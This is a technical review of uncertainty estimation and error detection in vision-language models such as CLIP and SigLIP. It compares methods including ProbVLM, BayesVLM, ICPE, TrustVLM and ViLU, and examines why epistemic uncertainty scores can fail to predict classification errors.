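Lin and colleagues used five datasets: ImageNet, Flowers (102 flower species), Food101, EuroSAT (satellite images) and DTD (47 texture classes). They ran ProbVLM, PCME++ and BayesVLM with the CLIP encoder ViT-B/32. The table shows the AUROC for error detection in percent, where 50 is chance. ICPE is their own method.

| Score on CLIP ViT-B/32 | ImageNet | Flowers | Food101 | EuroSAT | DTD |
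|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 80.7 | 86.3 | 87.1 | 63.3 | 77.0 |
| Entropy of the softmax | 78.3 | 85.2 | 85.6 | 61.0 | 76.4 |
| Highest cosine similarity | 65.8 | 72.7 | 74.6 | 45.7 | 66.2 |
| BayesVLM | 79.4 | 85.7 | 86.1 | 61.5 | 73.8 |
| PCME++ | 77.3 | 80.1 | 87.6 | 89.3 | 82.1 |
| ProbVLM | 50.2 | 43.1 | 52.9 | 42.7 | 46.6 |
| ICPE | 87.5 | 97.6 | 92.6 | 96.4 | 91.1 |

BayesVLM scores slightly below softmax confidence on all five datasets. ProbVLM is at chance level on ImageNet and below it on three other datasets, where its uncertainty tended to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Even with only 2,500 test images, the standard error of a chance-level AUROC is about 1.2 points, so sampling noise is unlikely to explain values near 43. However, the table has only one value per entry, and Ju and colleagues found that retraining the head can change the direction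 of ProbVLM's dropout score, so another training run might have given a different result.

PCME++ beats softmax confidence on three datasets, but the two were scored on different predictions. Lin and colleagues report that PCME++ is 77.6% accurate on ImageNet, compared with 62.0% for the unmodified CLIP model. On EuroSAT it is almost 99% accurate, which explains its very high AuPR there and almost certainly means that it was trained on labelled EuroSAT images. A fair test would compare the refitted model's uncertainty with its own softmax confidence on the same predictions, but the paper doesn't report that confidence.

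### Which score came from each method?

Lin and colleagues do not say which uncertainty score they took from each probabilistic method. For ProbVLM, it could be the predicted width, the dropout variance or their sum. ProbVLM's accuracy on Flowers was 59.3%, against 63.8% for CLIP, so they probably classified images with the head's reconstructed embedding rather than the original one.

*ViLU* reports an attempt to use ProbVLM as a baseline for failure prediction. Ranking images by the aleatoric uncertainty of the image embedding, which is the predicted width, gave results the paper describes as nearly random. Using ProbVLM's cross-modal loss as the score, with a softmax over the classes, didn't work either. The paper's tables omit ProbVLM, so there are no numbers to compare.

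ProbVLM's results are good in retrieval but unstable in classification. The predicted width also failed in classification, so the choice of score is unlikely to explain most of this difference. The task or the training data is a more likely cause.

It is also unclear how ProLIP's score was computed. Lin and colleagues list it with the CLIP ViT-B/16 results, but ProLIP is a separate model that makes its own predictions. Its ImageNet accuracy is 73.7%, compared with 66.7% for CLIP. ProLIP's AUROC is 70.6 on ImageNet, 80.7 on Flowers and 77.1 on Food101. In the same part of the table, the highest cosine similarity has AUROCs of 70.2, 80.0 and 77.6. The resemblance may be a coincidence, but it would also arise if Lin and colleagues had ranked ProLIP's predictions by their raw match scores, without a softmax. In that case, the result would be little evidence about ProLIP's predicted variances.

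### Baseline rows that belong to another model

The softmax results for ViT-B/16 appear to contain a copying error. On ImageNet, Flowers and Food101, the rows for highest cosine, softmax confidence and entropy are identical for CLIP ViT-B/16 and SigLIP on all three measures. Two different models could not plausibly produce 27 numbers that match to two decimal places.

| AUROC as printed | ImageNet | Flowers | Food101 | EuroSAT | DTD |
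|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence, CLIP ViT-B/16 | 84.2 | 93.5 | 91.4 | 76.2 | 80.0 |
| Softmax confidence, SigLIP | 84.2 | 93.5 | 91.4 | 74.9 | 82.1 |
| Temperature scaling, CLIP ViT-B/16 | 81.3 | 85.4 | 89.2 | 76.2 | 79.9 |
| Temperature scaling, SigLIP | 84.1 | 93.6 | 91.4 | 74.4 | 81.5 |

The repeated values most likely belong to SigLIP. Temperature scaling changes the constant that multiplies all the cosines before the softmax. This hardly changes the order of the confidence values, so temperature scaling and softmax confidence should have nearly the same AUROC on the same model. They do for SigLIP on ImageNet (84.2 and 84.1) but not for CLIP (84.2 and 81.3). *ViLU* also reports the AUROC of softmax confidence on ImageNet, with 81.0 for CLIP ViT-B/16 and 84.2 for SigLIP.

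ProLIP's 70.6 on ImageNet should therefore be compared with about 81, not 84.2. ProLIP still trails on all five datasets if we use the temperature-scaling row as a proxy for softmax confidence. The error also made ICPE's advantage look smaller, so its developers had nothing to gain from it.

### BayesVLM's calibration and error detection

Baumann and colleagues evaluated BayesVLM mainly by its calibration, which is the agreement between confidence and accuracy. Among predictions with 80% confidence, a well-calibrated model is right 80% of the time. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gaps:

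$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert \text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b \rvert$$

where n_b is the number of predictions in bin b and N is the total. Zero is ideal. The table averages their results over seven datasets, in percentage points.

| Model | Plain softmax | Temperature scaling | BayesVLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 | 6.2 | 3.8 | 2.3 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 | 5.8 | 3.1 | 2.8 |
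| SigLIP | 3.8 | 4.8 | 3.5 |

On ViT-B/32, BayesVLM had the lowest ECE on every dataset, but on SigLIP it was worse than plain softmax on four of the seven datasets. Google has not released SigLIP's training data, so Baumann and colleagues had to estimate the posterior from LAION-400M instead.

Good calibration doesn't imply good error detection. A model that classifies 62% of ImageNet images correctly and assigns 62% confidence to every prediction has an ECE of zero, but its AUROC for detecting errors is only 50. Baumann and colleagues name failure detection as a possible application of their method, but their zero-shot tests measure accuracy, calibration and the probability given to the right class.

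Two other groups tested error detection with BayesVLM on CLIP ViT-B/32, and they disagree:

| Dataset | Softmax, ICPE paper | BayesVLM, ICPE paper | Softmax, ViLU paper | BayesVLM, ViLU paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 80.7 | 79.4 | 80.8 | 81.5 |
| Flowers | 86.3 | 85.7 | 86.6 | 87.3 |
| Food101 | 87.1 | 86.1 | 86.4 | 87.8 |
| EuroSAT | 63.3 | 61.5 | 64.1 | 74.3 |

The softmax columns agree closely, so the difference must come from how the two groups ran or scored BayesVLM. Lin and colleagues found that BayesVLM reduced accuracy from 36.0% to 30.7% on EuroSAT and from 42.9% to 30.4% on DTD, and a loss of 12 points is large enough to suggest a problem with their setup. Baumann and colleagues saw losses of no more than about half a point on their seven datasets, though they didn't test EuroSAT or DTD in that experiment. The ViLU team used BayesVLM's official code and had no reason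 to make a rival method look good, so their numbers are probably more reliable.

BayesVLM also found wrong predictions better than softmax confidence did on web captions, where the model has to pick the right caption for an image from a batch of 1,024. Its AUROC was 87.1 on Conceptual Captions and 95.1 on LAION-400M, compared with 83.9 and 91.7 for softmax confidence.

These results are the best evidence that epistemic uncertainty can add information about errors beyond softmax confidence. BayesVLM starts from the same cosines and adjusts them only for uncertainty about the last layer's weights, so any improvement in the ranking should come from that uncertainty. But the gain on ImageNet is less than one point. BayesVLM can also change some predictions, and the paper doesn't separate this effect from the change in ranking.

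### Comparing an image with labelled examples

Lin and colleagues' method, ICPE, computes half of its score by comparing the image with labelled images of the same class, without using text embeddings. Before deployment, a user embeds the labelled training images with the frozen encoder and reduces each embedding v to 128 numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the embeddings vary most. ICPE then fits a multivariate Gaussian to each class c, using the mean μ_c and covariance Σ_c of that class's reduced embeddings.

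For a new image, CLIP picks a class ĉ in the usual way. ICPE calculates the log-density of the reduced embedding z under every class's Gaussian, and a softmax turns these values into a score for the predicted class:

$$s_d = \frac{\mathcal{N}(z;\, \mu_{\hat c}, \Sigma_{\hat c})}{\sum_c \mathcal{N}(z;\, \mu_c, \Sigma_c)}$$

The final uncertainty averages this score with the softmax confidence p_max:

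$$u = 1 - \frac{p_{\max} + s_d}{2}$$

In an invented example, CLIP labels two images "dog", each with a confidence of 0.88. The first has log-densities of −200 for dog and −206 for wolf, so s_d is 0.998 and the uncertainty is 0.06. The second has −210 for dog and −205 for wolf, so s_d is 0.007 and the uncertainty is 0.56. Softmax confidence cannot separate the two images, but ICPE marks the second as a likely error.

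The score s_d is the probability that a second classifier, trained on labelled images, gives to CLIP's answer. ICPE therefore detects errors largely by checking whether the two classifiers agree. This explains its AUROC of 96.4 on EuroSAT, where CLIP is right only 36% of the time but labelled images make the ten land types much easier to tell apart. The Gaussians also seem to account for most of the score's performance on other datasets. On ImageNet, s_d alone had an AUROC of 87.7, compared with 87.5 (ViT-B/32) and 88.0 (ViT-B/16) for the full score, which includes softmax confidence.

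Lin and colleagues describe the score as a measure of how typical an image is of its predicted class. The log-density does measure this, but the softmax removes much of that information. As with softmax confidence, an image that is far from every class can still have an s_d near 1 if one class is much closer than the others.

Dong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust Your Vision-Language Model's Prediction*, use a simpler comparison. Their method, TrustVLM, averages the embeddings of 16 labelled images per class into a prototype P. It then adds the cosine similarity between the new image and the prototype of the predicted class to the softmax confidence:

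$$\text{confidence} = p_{\max} + \cos(E(x), P_{\hat c})$$

The encoder E can be CLIP's own image encoder or a separate one, such as DINOv2, which learned from images without text. With CLIP ViT-B/16 on ten datasets, the average AUROC was 82.2 for softmax confidence, 84.7 for TrustVLM with CLIP's encoder and 87.0 for TrustVLM with DINOv2. About half of the gain came from using a second network. Similarity to the DINOv2 prototype alone had an AUROC of 77.2. Combining it with softmax confidence worked better than using either one, so the two contain different information. On ImageNet, TrustVLM with DINOv2 raised the AUROC from 81.0 to 83.4.

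Both methods depend on labelled images that resemble the ones they will be used on. Lin and colleagues fitted ICPE to ordinary ImageNet photographs and tested it with CLIP ViT-B/16 on three variants: ImageNet-V2 (newly collected photographs), ImageNet-C (artificially corrupted photographs), and ImageNet-A (natural photographs that an older classifier often gets wrong).

| AUROC | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-A |
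|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 81.3 | 81.5 | 76.1 |
| ICPE | 86.2 | 82.5 | 68.8 |
| ICPE, variances only | 85.3 | 83.5 | 70.3 |
| TrustVLM | 83.0 | 82.1 | 64.3 |

("Variances only" means that each Gaussian ignores the correlations between coordinates. This version does better when there are fewer than about 400 images per class.)

ICPE loses most of its advantage on corrupted photographs and is clearly worse than softmax confidence on ImageNet-A. This is probably because unusual photographs fall outside the Gaussian of their own class even when CLIP recognises them. Dong and colleagues found a milder version of the same failure in TrustVLM. With ImageNet prototypes, its AUROC on ImageNet-A was 75.9, against 76.1 for softmax confidence. With prototypes from ImageNet-A itself, its AUROC was 79.2, against 76.7 for softmax confidence.

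ICPE needs labelled images, and people often choose a zero-shot model because they have none for their task. The number needed is modest. Lin and colleagues report that ICPE beats the other methods on ImageNet with ten labelled images per class, or 10,000 images for 1,000 classes. It also tolerates some mismatch in the labels. When they replaced the 1,000 test labels with 548 broader categories and built each category's Gaussian from the most similar original classes, the AUROC was 77.3 for ICPE and 71.8 for softmax confidence.

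Someone who does have labels could also use them to improve the predictions. A variant of TrustVLM uses the prototypes to help choose the class, which raised average accuracy on the ten datasets from 63.6% to 76.3%. Its AUROC fell from 87.0 to 84.3, but its AURC improved from 0.168 to 0.112 because it made far fewer errors. For a user who wants accurate answers, improving the predictions helped more here than improving error detection would have.

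Lin and colleagues appear to have used this variant as their TrustVLM baseline, since they report 99.0% accuracy for it on Flowers, compared with 67.7% for CLIP. Using it makes the baseline look weaker on AUROC. On Flowers, they report 89.2 for TrustVLM, while Dong and colleagues report 95.1 for the version that keeps CLIP's predictions. ICPE's 98.3 is higher than both.

### Training a network to predict errors

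*ViLU* trains a small network to classify CLIP's predictions as right or wrong, rather than modeling a distribution of embeddings. The network takes the image embedding, the text embedding of the predicted class, and a weighted average of the text embeddings of all candidate classes. An attention layer computes the weights for each image, so similar candidates can influence the result. The output ŷ is the estimated probability of an error.

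Training uses images for which the right class is known. The loss is the average over a batch of a penalty for each image:

$$\text{penalty} = \begin{cases} -w \log \hat y & \text{if CLIP's prediction is wrong} \\ -\log(1-\hat y) & \text{if CLIP's prediction is right} \end{cases} \qquad w = \log\!\left(1 + \frac{n_{\text{right}}}{n_{\text{wrong}}}\right)$$

where n_right and n_wrong are the numbers of right and wrong predictions in the batch.

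The weight w stops the network from ignoring errors when they are rare. It is about 0.9 if 60% of the predictions are right and about 3 if 95% are right.

ViLU had the best AUROC on all 13 classification datasets in the paper, including 89.5 on ImageNet, 98.7 on Flowers and 94.8 on Food101. At the threshold that accepts 95% of correct predictions, softmax confidence also accepted an average of 70.6% of the errors across these datasets, compared with about 30% for ViLU. On images and captions from LAION-400M, ViLU had an AUROC of 97.3 and softmax confidence had 91.7.

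ViLU and ProbVLM both work with CLIP's final embeddings, so ViLU's result on ImageNet shows that those embeddings contain much more information about errors than ProbVLM's uncertainty captures.

One of the paper's ablations suggests why a score based on the image alone does poorly. When the network received only the image embedding, its AUROC on ImageNet was 78.7, slightly below that of softmax confidence, even though it had trained on CLIP's errors. Adding the text embedding of the predicted class raised it to 88.8. Whether CLIP misclassifies an image depends on the other classes. A photograph of a container ship is easy to classify if the other classes are animals and difficult if one of them is "ocean liner". ProbVLM's widths and encoder dropout give each image a single score that doesn't depend on the list of classes.

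ViLU's advantage shrinks on unfamiliar tasks. The developers trained a version on 12 million captioned web images, with softmax confidence as an additional input, and applied it to 12 classification datasets without further training. On average, it accepted 68.6% of the errors at the same threshold, compared with 70.5% for softmax confidence. In the paper's table, it did worse than softmax confidence on four datasets, including Stanford Cars, where it accepted 84.1% of the errors compared with 73.4%, although the paper's text describes it as better on all 12.

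A newer error predictor, *FailSAE* (Ma, Liu and Zhu, 2026), passes vectors from the second-to-last layer of CLIP's encoder through a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses each vector as a small number of active features from a set of 49,152. Many of these features correspond to recognisable things, such as an acoustic guitar. A classifier then uses the 300 most active features to predict whether CLIP's answer is correct, a mistake on an ordinary image, a mistake on a corrupted image, or a mistake on an image altered by an attacker.

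On CLIP ViT-B/16, FailSAE separated right from wrong predictions with an AUROC of 93.9 on CIFAR-10, 85.6 on CIFAR-100 and 81.4 on ImageNet. The same type of classifier without the sparse features reached only 64.6 on ImageNet. Ma and colleagues did not include softmax confidence or ViLU among their baselines, and softmax results from other papers aren't comparable because the FailSAE test set mixes clean, corrupted and attacked images. Attacks are designed to cause errors, so a classifier can detect many of the errors by recognising traces of an attack. Softmax confidence has an AUROC of about 81 on ordinary ImageNet images, but comparing that with FailSAE's 81.4 doesn't show which method is better.

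### How predicting errors differs from estimating epistemic uncertainty

An error predictor such as ViLU estimates the probability that the chosen class ĉ is not the true class y, given the image x and the list of candidate classes C:

$$P(\hat c \neq y \mid x, C)$$

How much an image's embedding varies across plausible encoder weights doesn't depend on the true class or the list of candidate classes, so this variation can differ from the probability of a wrong prediction even if both are calculated exactly.

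A good error predictor should flag an image of an animal so blurred that it is equally likely to be a dog or a wolf, but a purely epistemic score should not. Lin and colleagues observe that ICPE seems to respond mostly to this kind of ambiguity. One of their examples is an ImageNet picture that could count as either a cowboy boot or a cowboy hat.

Error predictors can also learn which mistakes a model makes repeatedly. If CLIP classifies nearly every Alaskan malamute as a husky, a predictor can learn from a few dozen labelled examples that "husky" is an unreliable answer for dogs that look like that. An epistemic score doesn't use those labels, and it stays low if every plausible version of CLIP makes the same mistake.

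Epistemic uncertainty should have an advantage on kinds of images that nobody has labelled. An error predictor trained only on mistakes on photographs has no direct evidence about drawings. ViLU's predictor, trained on ImageNet and tested on ImageNet-Sketch, accepted 73.1% of the errors, slightly more than the 70.9% for softmax confidence. Adding five labelled drawings per class reduced ViLU's rate to 54.4%. An ideal epistemic score would rise on drawings that the encoder had not learned to interpret, without requiring any labelled ones.

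## Why can epistemic uncertainty be unrelated or opposed to error?

An epistemic score can fail to track error because it does not measure what the encoder has failed to learn, or because it measures this correctly but most of the errors have another cause. Either could explain the reversals in ProbVLM's results, and the correlation with error is not enough to tell which.

### A correct score with a negative correlation

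Suppose a model labels 1,000 photographs. Half are of dogs in typical poses, and half are of teapots with unusual shapes. The candidate classes include many dog breeds, one class for teapots and one for watering cans.

The encoder's training data contained a huge number of dog photographs, so every plausible version of the encoder places a given dog photograph at nearly the same point, and its epistemic uncertainty is low. But several breeds lie close to that point, and the model picks the wrong one 40% of the time. Unusual teapots were rare in training, so their embeddings vary more between versions and their epistemic uncertainty is high. Few other classes look like a teapot, however, so the model mistakes only 10% of them for watering cans.

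| Photographs | Epistemic uncertainty | Wrong | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 typical dogs | Low | 200 | 300 |
| 500 unusual teapots | High | 50 | 450 |

With high uncertainty and errors both coded as 1, the correlation is

$$r = \frac{0.05 - 0.5 \times 0.25}{\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5 \times 0.25 \times 0.75}} = -0.35$$

where 0.05 is the share of photographs with both high uncertainty and a wrong label. A randomly chosen error has a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen right answer with probability 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08, and the two tie with probability 0.44. The AUROC is therefore 0.08 + 0.22 = 0.30. A system that withheld the uncertain half of its answers would lower its accuracy from 75% to 60%.

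Yet the score is correct for every photograph, because the encoder has learned less about odd teapots than about dogs. The negative correlation shows that the score detects errors badly here, but it doesn't show that the score mismeasures ignorance. Ju and colleagues go further and call ProbVLM's epistemic estimates unreliable because they correlate poorly or negatively with error. The estimates may well be unreliable, but showing this requires a different test, such as training the encoder on more teapots and checking whether the score for teapots falls.

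Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, found a milder case in real data. They tested 18 uncertainty methods on ImageNet with ResNet-50, a conventional image classifier. The Mahalanobis method, which scores an image by the distance of its internal features from those of the training classes, was the best at telling slightly corrupted photographs from clean ones. But on the clean photographs, it could not tell right predictions from wrong ones. (It was also the only method tuned on those corruptions, and its lead disappeared when the corruption was stronger.)

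### Similar classes and wrong labels

The dog errors in the example come from classes that look alike. Ju and colleagues suggest that this kind of confusion explains why their own method's score stopped tracking error when they applied it to SigLIP and ordinary photographs. Their results for encoder dropout on SigLIP fit this explanation, since the score did not track error on ImageNet but did on drawings and artistic renditions, where unfamiliar content should cause more of the errors. ProbVLM's results fit less well, because its score was fully reversed on ObjectNet with two of the three web datasets, even though ObjectNet's unusual poses should also cause errors through unfamiliarity.

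Wrong labels in a test set create apparent errors that no score could predict from the image. Suppose a model is truly wrong on 10% of images, a perfect score ranks all of those above the rest, and 5% of the test labels are wrong at random. Out of 1,000 predictions, 100 are real errors, and the test also counts 45 right answers as errors. The score ranks these 45 no higher than other right answers, so the AUROC is

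$$\frac{100 \times 1 + 45 \times 0.5}{145} = 0.84$$

instead of 1. Random labelling mistakes can therefore weaken the relation between uncertainty and error, but they cannot reverse it. A reversal requires errors to be more common among images with low uncertainty, as they are among the dogs.

Researchers could test both causes without running any model again. ImageNet-ReaL, a relabelled version of ImageNet's test images, has labels from several annotators for each image. Recomputing the AUROC with only the errors these annotators confirm would show the effect of bad labels. Recomputing it with similar classes merged would show the effect of confusion between them.

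### The list of candidate classes

Merging classes can reverse the result of the dog-and-teapot example. If a single "dog" class replaces all the breeds, the 200 dog errors disappear and only the 50 teapot errors remain. The AUROC rises from 0.30 to 0.76, although the encoder, the photographs and the uncertainty scores do not change. A score computed from the image alone therefore has no fixed relation to error.

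For an image embedding v and a predicted class ĉ, the margin over the closest competitor is

$$m = \cos(v, t_{\hat c}) - \max_{c \neq \hat c} \cos(v, t_c)$$

where t is the text embedding of a class. If another plausible encoder shifts v by a small amount δ, the margin over class c changes by δ · (t_ĉ − t_c). Only movement along the line between the two text embeddings matters for the choice between them. The formal definition of epistemic uncertainty, however, adds up the variance in every direction.

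An image's epistemic uncertainty doesn't show whether its embedding scatters in a direction that could change the answer. In the earlier example of a dog-like animal, "dog" had a cosine of 0.27 and "wolf" 0.25, so the margin was 0.02. Suppose the two texts have a cosine of 0.9 with each other, so they are 0.45 apart, and the image's epistemic uncertainty is 0.05. If the embedding scatters equally in all 512 directions, the margin has a standard deviation of about 0.004, and practically every plausible encoder answers "dog". If the uncertainty is still 0.05 but all the scatter lies along the line between "dog" and "wolf", the standard deviation is 0.1, and about 42% of the encoders answer "wolf".

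The best evidence for this explanation is still the ablation in *ViLU*, where an error predictor did much better when given the predicted class as well as the image. A more direct test would use encoder dropout. Each dropout pass already produces an embedding, so researchers could compute the variance of the margin across these passes and compare its AUROC with that of the usual score.

ProbVLM heads that differed only in their random seed had opposite correlations with error. They all ranked the same images with the same classes, so the cause must lie in the heads, not the class list.

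### What dropout in a head measures

Let θ stand for the encoder's weights and ζ for those of a ProbVLM head. If both sets of weights are uncertain and independent of each other, the total variance of the head's reconstruction ẑ is approximately

$$\operatorname{Tr}(\operatorname{Cov}(\hat z)) \approx \operatorname{Tr}\!\left(J_z \operatorname{Cov}_\theta(z)\, J_z^{\top}\right) + \operatorname{Tr}\!\left(J_\zeta \operatorname{Cov}(\zeta)\, J_\zeta^{\top}\right)$$

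The matrix J_z describes how the reconstruction responds to small changes in the embedding, and J_ζ describes how it responds to small changes in the head's weights. A head that reconstructs embeddings accurately passes small changes through almost unaltered, so the first term is close to the encoder's epistemic uncertainty. But ProbVLM keeps the encoder fixed, which makes the first term zero, so its dropout score estimates only the second term.

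Training the head to reconstruct the original embedding keeps the centre of the distribution close to that embedding, but it gives the head no examples of how z would move under other encoder weights. Upadhyay and colleagues argue that this training makes the head's uncertainty a good proxy for the frozen encoder's. The proxy can work only if the head and the encoder happen to be uncertain about the same kinds of image.

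The arithmetic of dropout gives a reason to doubt this. Suppose dropout switches off each unit before the head's last layer with probability p, and the remaining units are scaled up to compensate, as is standard. If the units have activations a_i and weights w_i, the variance of an output coordinate is

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\sum_i w_i^2 a_i^2$$

An output of 0.2 could come from one unit with an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.1, or from two units with activations of 1 and the same weight. With p = 0.1, the variance is 0.0044 in the first case and 0.0022 in the second, although the reconstruction is identical. A head's random starting weights partly determine which arrangement it learns for a given kind of image. This could explain why heads trained with different seeds ranked the same images so differently.

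The encoder dropout results only partly support this explanation. Encoder dropout was more reliable than ProbVLM on CLIP but also failed on some SigLIP benchmarks, so moving dropout from the head to the encoder only partly solves the problem.

Researchers could test the proxy directly by training several small CLIP-style encoders on the same data from different random starts, then checking whether a head's dropout variance is higher for images on which the encoders disagree. Independently trained encoders use different coordinate systems, so researchers would have to compare each image's similarities to a fixed set of texts instead of its embeddings.

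### Different training data

The head also learns from far less data than the encoder. In Ju and colleagues' tests on CLIP, the head was trained on 500,000 image-text pairs and the encoder on about two billion. Even if both sets came from the same source, a subject that appeared in 8,000 of the encoder's pairs would appear in only about two of the head's. The head could therefore be uncertain about subjects that the encoder handles well.

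A mismatch between the sources of the head's and the encoder's training data is unlikely to be the main problem, because ProbVLM usually did worst on CLIP when trained on LAION, the source of those encoders' training data. The noise in LAION could particularly harm ProbVLM, because its cross-modal loss pulls each reconstruction towards the paired text.

There is also evidence that uncertainty scores transfer poorly to new data. In *URL*, Kirchhof, Mucsányi and colleagues (2023) trained eleven uncertainty methods on ImageNet and tested them on images of birds, cars and products from online shops. They counted an embedding as correct if its nearest neighbour in the test set belonged to the same class, and measured the AUROC for detecting incorrect ones. The two best methods, one that learned probabilistic embeddings and one that predicted the classifier's loss, averaged 0.57. An ordinary ResNet-50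 trained on labelled images of the test classes reached 0.68 using the entropy of its class probabilities. Methods that estimated uncertainty well on ImageNet did not necessarily do so on the new datasets.

The benchmark tested image models whose encoders and uncertainty scores were trained on the same images. It therefore shows how much the scores worsen on new test data, but not how much they worsen when a head is trained on different data from its encoder. To measure that second effect, researchers could train heads on increasing shares of an encoder's own training pairs, once with the original texts and once with cleaned captions. Improvement with more pairs would suggest that the amount of data matters, and improvement with cleaned captions would suggest that noise in the texts does.

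### Attacks that lower uncertainty

An attacker can raise a model's error and lower its uncertainty at the same time. An adversarial attack makes tiny changes to an image's pixels, chosen to increase the model's loss. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (Lu, Tao and colleagues, 2026) tested three such attacks on CLIP ViT-B/32 with 16 datasets, changing each pixel value by at most 1/255 of its range. Each attack cut average accuracy from 64% to below 6%, though the paper's tables disagree on the exact figures. On most datasets, the entropy of CLIP's class probabilities also fell, which means the model became more confident in its predictions.

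This happens because the attack keeps moving the embedding away from the right text even after the prediction is wrong, often towards a particular wrong text. Suppose the animal in the earlier example is a dog, and an attack changes the cosines for "dog", "wolf" and "cat" from 0.27, 0.25 and 0.21 to 0.22, 0.30 and 0.21. The prediction changes from "dog" with a confidence of 0.88 to "wolf" with a confidence of 0.9995.

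Lu and colleagues also derive an epistemic score from the cosines:

$$\text{epistemic score} = \frac{C}{\alpha_0 + C}, \qquad \alpha_0 = \sum_{k=1}^{C} \alpha_k$$

where C is the number of candidate classes and α_k grows with the cosine between the image and the text of class k. The score is low when the image matches the class texts well on average.

They observed that the score can mislead even without an attack. It is low on EuroSAT's satellite images and PCAM's microscope images of tissue, although both are far from the natural images that dominate CLIP's training. CLIP's accuracy is 43% on EuroSAT and 52% on PCAM, where guessing between the two classes would give about 50%. The score is probably low because the class texts in such a specialised dataset resemble one another. An image then matches all of them about equally well, which lowers the score without helping the model choose.

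The proposed remedy, UCAT, trains the image encoder to give attacked images a distribution over class probabilities similar to that of their clean versions. It raised average accuracy under attack to about 31% and reduced the loss of entropy, but accuracy on clean images fell from 64% to 54%.

Attacks cannot explain the reversals on ordinary benchmarks, whose images were unaltered. Lu and colleagues also scored CLIP's own outputs rather than those of a probabilistic head. A head would probably have the same weakness, because an attacked image whose embedding lands among those of ordinary wolf pictures would resemble familiar data. Running ProbVLM and encoder dropout on clean and attacked versions of the same images would show whether it does.

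### Can aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty be separated?

For classifiers, the usual way to separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty starts from the predictions of several plausible models:

$$\underbrace{H\big[\mathbb{E}_\theta\, p(y \mid x, \theta)\big]}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\theta\, H\big[p(y \mid x, \theta)\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{I(y; \theta \mid x)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

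H is entropy, and the last term, the mutual information, measures how much the models disagree. Suppose the only options are "dog" and "wolf". If two equally plausible models both give "dog" a probability of 0.5, the total uncertainty is 1 bit, all aleatoric. If one gives 0.9 and the other 0.1, the total is still 1 bit, but 0.53 bits of it are epistemic.

In practice, the two parts are hard to separate. Mucsányi and colleagues applied this formula to twelve methods on ImageNet and found that the aleatoric and epistemic estimates had rank correlations of 0.78 to 0.99 with each other. Some correlation is unavoidable because ambiguous images come from regions with fewer training examples, but they estimate that this explains a correlation of at most 0.45. Most of the 18 methods also detected errors about as well as a plain classifier, with AUROCs within 0.014 of the classifier's.

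This makes it difficult to use an epistemic score to detect errors. A score that also rises with ambiguity can detect errors on ambiguous images, but it isn't purely epistemic. The Mahalanobis score was unrelated to human disagreement about the labels, as a purely epistemic score should be, but it failed to detect errors on familiar photographs.

Ambiguity can also make it harder to use uncertainty to detect errors that come from a model's ignorance. In *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026) found that the error rate of question-answering language models rose strongly with uncertainty when a question had one clear answer, but was similar at low and high uncertainty when it had several plausible answers. They cite a 2025 proof by Tomov and colleagues that scores based on ensembles or on the consistency of repeated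 answers are guaranteed to correlate with epistemic uncertainty only if there is no aleatoric uncertainty. A photograph with two acceptable labels could cause the same problem for an image model.

The size of a model may also matter. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, combined trained networks into groups, averaged the predictions within each group and measured the disagreement between groups. This disagreement vanishes as the groups grow, because all the averages approach the same value. Suppose half of all trained networks give "dog" a probability of 0.9 and the other half 0.1. The standard deviation is then 0.4 across single networks but only 0.05 across averages of 64 networks, and the epistemic part of the uncertainty drops from 0.53 bits to less than 0.01. The total is still about 1 bit, so almost all of it now counts as aleatoric under the formula, even though the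 networks inside each group disagree as much as before.

Kirsch suspects that wide networks average over their own units in a similar way. In his tests on handwritten digits, wider networks had lower epistemic uncertainty at about the same accuracy. But lower scores aren't necessarily less useful. The wider networks were slightly better at telling digits from pictures of clothing, whereas his explicit groups of networks slowly got worse at detecting unfamiliar images. This collapse is therefore only a possible cause of weak scores for CLIP. It could matter if so little disagreement remained that the noise from using only ten dropout passes determined the ranking.

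*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* raises a more basic objection, that the division between the two kinds depends on which data the developers would collect. Bickford Smith and colleagues define the reducible part of uncertainty as the current total minus what would remain on average after unlimited new data from a specified source. In the dog-and-teapot example, millions more web photographs captioned "dog" might not reduce the confusion between breeds, but photographs labelled by breed probably would, so the same errors could count as reducible or irreducible depending on the source. The definition of epistemic uncertainty remains in dispute, and *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) rejects the most common one in its title.

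### Should uncertainty predict error?

Some researchers hold that an uncertainty score must predict error to be correct. When presenting their benchmark, Kirchhof and colleagues adopt the principle that "Uncertainty quantification is loss prediction". By this standard, the score in the dog-and-teapot example is wrong, because it assigns low uncertainty to the photographs with the most errors.

Whether an embedding is wrong depends on the task. An embedding that places an Alaskan malamute among the huskies is wrong for naming breeds but good for telling dogs from teapots. The argument for applying the principle to embeddings therefore goes too far in claiming that a wrong embedding leads to wrong predictions in every later task, so that a single score per image can be useful whatever the task is.

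The principle itself has a sound basis in decision theory. Bickford Smith and colleagues define uncertainty as the loss that a model expects from its best available action:

$$h = \min_a \mathbb{E}_{p(y \mid x)}\big[\ell(a, y)\big]$$

Here ℓ(a, y) is the loss from action a when the true answer is y. If the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, the best action is to choose the most probable class, and h equals one minus its probability. For a system that only needs to avoid wrong labels, the uncertainty measure is therefore one minus the softmax confidence, the simple baseline that most probabilistic methods failed to beat.

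But h is the loss expected under the model's own probabilities, and the actual loss can be very different. For example, the attacked photograph of a dog has an expected loss of 0.0005 and an actual loss of 1. Bickford Smith and colleagues therefore call for tests against outside data.

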